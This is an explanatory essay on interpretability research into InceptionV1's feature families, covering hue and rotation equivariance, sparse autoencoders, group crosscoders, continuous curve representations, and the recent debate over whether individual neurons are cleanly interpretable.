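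A claim that InceptionV1's center-surround units are clean hue-shifted copies of each other is ambiguous without a specified color space and a rule for colors that the shift moves outside the valid range. A 120° shift avoids this ambiguity because both definitions of a hue shift give the same image, but it compares only units whose hues are 120° apart.

Image rotation has a milder version of the problem, because any angle other than a multiple of 90° requires interpolating between pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

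### Learned and built-in equivariance

No one seems to have compared a learned hue family directly with a built-in one. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, make this comparison for rotation, using a method that doesn't require matching up individual units. They measure how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, repeat this with the inputs rotated, and compare the two tables of similarities. Reordering the units doesn't change these similarities, so a perfect family gives a mismatch of zero.

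For networks that process sets of points, training without rotated examples reduced the mismatch from 0.46 to 0.042, and training with them instead reduced it to 0.009. The mismatch was zero in networks with built-in rotation. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, likewise found that altered training images, convolutions and a smaller network all increase learned equivariance to geometric transformations. The similarity method could work for hue, but a layer that ignores hue would also score zero, so a low mismatch wouldn't prove that a family of copies exists.

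*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) is the closest work on hue. Sun moved an object's hue around the color wheel in small steps and split the resulting changes in trained vision networks' activations into waves that repeat once per circuit, twice per circuit, and so on. The first two waves accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation. A hue shift of δ advances the phase of the first wave by δ and that of the second by 2δ, so most of the variation is predictable from the hue shift, whether or not the units form evenly spaced copies.

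However, most of this regularity doesn't come from training. Under the same protocol, the share was 98% in an untrained network and 87% in a trained one. Input colors already vary smoothly around the color wheel, and even random weights preserve much of that smoothness. A smooth response to hue is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a hue family, unless the response is smoother than it was in the same network before training.

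Sun also tried to predict the activations for a shifted hue from the original ones. A single linear rule for the whole color wheel failed, but a rule that depended on the starting hue succeeded. In a network with built-in sharing across hue, one fixed reordering of the copies works from any starting hue, at least for the hue shifts built into the network.

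## Whether the families survive when neurons are decomposed

All the families described so far consist of single units, which could give a distorted picture of them. If a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, only part of its activity belongs to the family it was sorted into. A family can also seem to lack a member that the layer represents with a combination of units. And people notice tidy units first, so a family may look neat partly because its units were the easy ones to sort.

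### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (patterns it distinguishes) than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

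A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to recover these directions. It approximates a layer's activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is the feature's strength, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the approximation error plus λ times the total strength, Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once.

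Suppose a layer has just two curve units, for curves facing 0° and 90°, and a curve facing 45° activates both at 0.7. The autoencoder needs a total strength of 1.4 to reproduce this with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only about 1 if it also has a third direction, (0.7, 0.7). If such curves are common, the penalty favors a separate feature for them, even though the network has no third unit.

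### Units that split and gaps that fill

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers in the April 2020 taxonomy. The autoencoders had twice as many features as units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the mixed layers. The results differ from the earlier descriptions, as three units illustrate.

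| Unit | Earlier description | Main features in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1, unit 44 | Unclassified | Brightness gradients in several orientations, color contrast, complex Gabor filters |
| mixed3b, unit 376 | Boundary detector that prefers fur on one side | A general boundary and a fur boundary, both in the same orientation |
| mixed3b, unit 359 | Double curve detector | Two single curves and a double curve |

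Unit 44 helps to represent color contrast, although it fits no family in the taxonomy. A count of the units that people recognized therefore gives an incomplete picture of what conv2d1 represents.

However, a mixed unit isn't proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that don't overlap but don't line up with the units either. For example, if one unit stores the sum of a color filter and a striped filter, and another stores their difference, both look mixed even though there are only two features for two units. This could partly explain unit 44.

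Schubert and colleagues found that four boundary detectors, including unit 376, have very similar weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Those weights may be a good guide to the general half of what unit 376 does. But the unit also prefers fur, which makes one side of the boundary different from the other. Unlike a general boundary detector, a detector for fur on the left can't give the same response when the image is rotated 180 degrees. Photographs containing fur could therefore make unit 376 look like a poor copy of the other three even if their general parts match.

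For curves, Gorton repeated the earlier test with drawn stimuli. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations that no unit responded to. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature in the table was a failure of the autoencoder, and so trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. That feature's maximum activation fell, and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features one finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

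Gorton calls the work a very early report. The examples seemed representative, but Gorton did not try to show this systematically. Gorton also did not compare the results with those from an untrained network, a comparison that Sun's hue experiment showed to be important.

Another limit is that Gorton trained only on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, to save computation. Gorton expected each feature to stay within one branch, but a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b contradicted this. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of their positive weights there, others had almost none there, and many seemed to extend over several branches. An autoencoder trained on one branch therefore misses some features, though the results for curves are probably the least affected because curve features were among the most concentrated.

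The choice of branches is a bigger problem for color. All nine of mixed3a's black-and-white versus color detectors are in its 5×5 branch, which the autoencoder did not cover, and mixed3b's 5×5 branch has no color units. Gorton included every unit in the three earlier layers, so they are a better place to look for color families. High-low frequency detectors 70, 110 and 136 should be in mixed3a's 3×3 branch if the layer's units are numbered branch by branch, but Gorton reports nothing about them.

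### Matching features across rotations

A sparse autoencoder doesn't identify which of its features are rotated copies of each other. The group crosscoder, which Gorton trained on rotated and reflected images in October 2024, finds these copies automatically. It learns features shared across 32 versions of an image, whereas ordinary crosscoders learn features shared across several layers.

For each chosen point in an image, the crosscoder receives mixed3b's 480 activations and predicts the activations at the matching point in all 32 versions of the image, 15,360 numbers in total. Each feature's direction therefore consists of 32 blocks of 480 numbers. Each block shows how the layer responds to the feature's pattern after one of the transformations.

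Four quarter turns are enough to show how this identifies a family. Let R, T, L and B be the activations when only the unit for fine texture at the right, top, left or bottom responds. As the image turns counterclockwise, the features for texture at the right and at the top have the blocks

f_right = (R, T, L, B)

f_top = (T, L, B, R).

Compared block by block, they have nothing in common. Moving each block of f_right one place to the left, with the first wrapping around to the end, makes them identical. The similarity score tries every such rearrangement and keeps the best match:

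S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g·f_j),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Here it rises from 0 to 1.

The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. A line feature might have the blocks (V, H, V, H), where V and H are the responses to a vertical and a horizontal line. Its first and third blocks match, so the response repeats after 180°. The real crosscoder uses steps of 22.5°, so the matching blocks are eight places apart. Gorton used this symmetry to tell line features from curve features, which repeat only after a full turn.

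An uneven family can still get a perfect score. Suppose the "top" unit responds only half as strongly as the others. The two features become (R, ½T, L, B) and (½T, L, B, R), which still match exactly after one step. This happens in any network, because turning an image first only reorders its rotated versions. A high score therefore shows that two features represent rotated versions of one pattern and that the layer carries enough information to recognize both, but not that the layer responds to them equally. Comparing the lengths of the blocks within a feature would reveal unequal responses, since the ½T block is half as long as the others. Gorton compares the blocks only by cosine, which doesn't depend on length.

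A missing member would be easier to detect, because if mixed3b carried no information about texture at the top, the crosscoder couldn't learn a feature for it from the untransformed image.

Gorton then used UMAP, a method that places similar items close together, to plot the features. They formed clusters that largely correspond to the families from the 2020 taxonomy. One cluster contains divots and corners, and changes gradually from angular shapes to curved ones. In a similar plot for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the families were much less distinct.

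Some of this improvement comes directly from the score, which treats rotated copies as nearly identical and so tends to group them together. The agreement with the hand-made families is better evidence, because the training didn't use those labels. But Gorton judged this agreement from the plots and gives no measure of it.

Gorton doesn't discuss any cluster for color or for changes of texture. Mixed3b comes one layer after the main high-low frequency family. It does contain color units, but there is no reason for rotation alone to make different hues cluster. Center-surround features for green and purple would have the blocks (G, G, G, G) and (P, P, P, P), and no reordering of the blocks can turn one into the other.

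Finding hue families would require hue-shifted images as well. Gorton suggests hue and scale as extensions, but no one seems to have tried either. Six hue shifts combined with 16 rotations would give 96 versions of each image. The families should then differ as follows.

| Feature | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Hue shifts that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Color center-surround | All | None |
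| Color contrast | None alone, but 180° together with a 180° hue shift | None alone, but 180° together with a half turn |
| High-low frequency | None | All, except for a slight green-magenta preference |
| Black-and-white center, color around it | All | All |

Scale would be harder to include, because the blocks couldn't wrap around and the crosscoder would have to cover several layers as well as several sizes.

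### One continuous curve family

In the example with two curve units, the autoencoder could add more than one extra direction, such as features for 30° and 60°, or for every 10°, if the penalty made this worthwhile. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened with InceptionV1's curves. On this view, the units and the features that fill the gaps are samples of one continuous structure, and the autoencoder, not the network, determines the number of features.

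Their alternative groups directions into blocks:

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g.

D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g contains a coordinate for each. The model keeps only the few blocks with the longest z_g, but it can use every coordinate within those blocks. The length of z_g shows how strongly a curve is present, and the relative sizes of its coordinates show which way the curve faces.

Fel and colleagues first tested this on artificial data built by adding points from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The block models recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure that the block models assume, so the result shows that they work when that assumption holds.

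In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve's orientation θ goes around the circle, the block's contribution m(θ) traces a closed loop, apart from a constant:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ).

The sum runs over ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a_ω and b_ω are vectors. The component with ω = 1 repeats after 360° and accounts for 59% of the variance. The components that repeat after 180° and 120° account for 18% and 12%, and all higher components together account for the remaining 11%.

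These shares don't distinguish a continuous loop from an ordinary family of copies. If a layer has many evenly spaced units whose bell-shaped tuning curves have a standard deviation σ of 30°, the share of component ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²), with σ in radians. The first three shares are then 64%, 28% and 7%. Fel and colleagues found that the measured shares were far from those of a random baseline, but the shares from a row of similar detectors would be too. The loop and the row of detectors are two descriptions of the same activations. The stronger evidence for the loop is that one block, separate from the rest of the layer's activity, could hold every orientation.

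Fel and colleagues also use the loop to explain why some families repeat after 180°. They say that those units read the second component. This must be true as a description, since any response that repeats after 180° contains only even values of ω. Showing that such units get their response from the curve block, and not from a separate circuit for lines, would require looking at the weights.

If the loop is the better description, the number of units in a family matters less, because 10 curve detectors could sample the same loop as 24. Equivariance would depend on how evenly the position on the loop changes with orientation. Rotating the image by δ should turn the component with frequency ω by ωδ. This can hold for every angle, whereas reordering the units can match only some rotations.

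### What a loop would predict for hue and texture

No one seems to have looked for such a loop in the hue or high-low frequency families, though the earlier findings about their circuits suggest what it should look like.

If color units have the tuning curve max(0, cos(h − h_i)), where h_i is the preferred hue, the first component would hold 84% of the variance over hue and the second 15%. If inhibition between neighboring hues narrows the tuning curves from layer to layer, the higher components should hold a larger share in later layers. Measuring those shares would test whether tuning sharpens across layers, as Olah and colleagues' hue circuit implies, without requiring a choice of which units to include.

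Uneven spacing wouldn't change the shares, because each unit contributes the same amount to each component whatever its preferred hue, but it would change the loop's shape. Four units with preferred hues of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° trace a circle in the first component. With preferred hues of 0°, 60°, 180° and 240°, they trace an ellipse about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. A network with more units tuned to orange and blue than to other hues should therefore have a stretched hue loop, in which equal hue shifts produce unequal changes.

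Color contrast units depend on two angles, hue and direction, so they would sample a surface. A component with m cycles around the color wheel and n around the circle of directions is multiplied by (−1)^(m + n) when both angles increase by 180°. The units' responses must stay the same under that change, so m + n must be even. A large component with m = 1 and n = 2 would mean that a half turn is not equivalent to a 180° hue shift, perhaps because of differences in brightness.

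High-low frequency detectors should form a loop over direction, as curve detectors do, with a large first component. The boundary detectors that sum both polarities should lose that component and keep the second. Scale is again different, because a range of sizes would form an open curve.

### The case for single units

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's messy units. The essay attributes the messiness to problems in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying it. Cammarata led the work on curve detectors and contributed to *Structuring Sparsity*.

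The cat-and-car unit is one of its main examples. Cammarata now thinks the unit prefers V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata also describes more than a hundred "pose" units in InceptionV1, each responding to one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

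The retrained networks are stronger evidence than new interpretations of old units. Cammarata found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. The network stayed broadly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had units for coarser categories, such as cars in general, instead of mixtures of unrelated things. The improvement resembles the cleaner first-layer filters in the TF-Slim version of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues attributed to batch normalization.

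However, most of that argument concerns late layers, while the color and high-low frequency families are in early layers, which people could already interpret fairly well. The other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. InceptionV1's units have only a positive pole, because max(0, …) removes the negative one.

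Cammarata's earlier project found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but in a different model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons to process each word. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as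 with autoencoder features.

In a related Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about two topics with little in common, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

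The same approach could change the interpretation of unit 44 in conv2d1. Brightness gradients, color contrasts and stripes are different patterns, but each involves a change across a small patch, and the line detectors in conv2d2 could use any of them. If unit 44 connects mostly to line detectors, its mixture would serve one purpose, but if it connects separately to color units and texture units, Gorton's split is the better account.

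According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The objection applies to vision too, since a broad enough description can cover almost any set of images. "V shapes" is a better explanation than most because it predicts responses to new images, and those predictions can be wrong. Other researchers still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, takes this view and treats superposition as an obstacle to reading a network's weights.

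Even if Cammarata is right, a unit with one clear function can still be a sample of a continuous structure. For example, the network could have learned a detector for fine texture on the right rotated by 10° without changing what the family represents. The argument for single units therefore addresses the concern that units mix unrelated features better than the concern about how many members a family has.

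If poor training caused the irregularities in the original InceptionV1, the cleaner, retrained versions should have smaller gaps between their curve detectors and fewer boundary detectors with a side preference for fur. If the gaps remain in networks whose units are otherwise easy to interpret, they are more likely to reflect how few units a network needs to cover every orientation.
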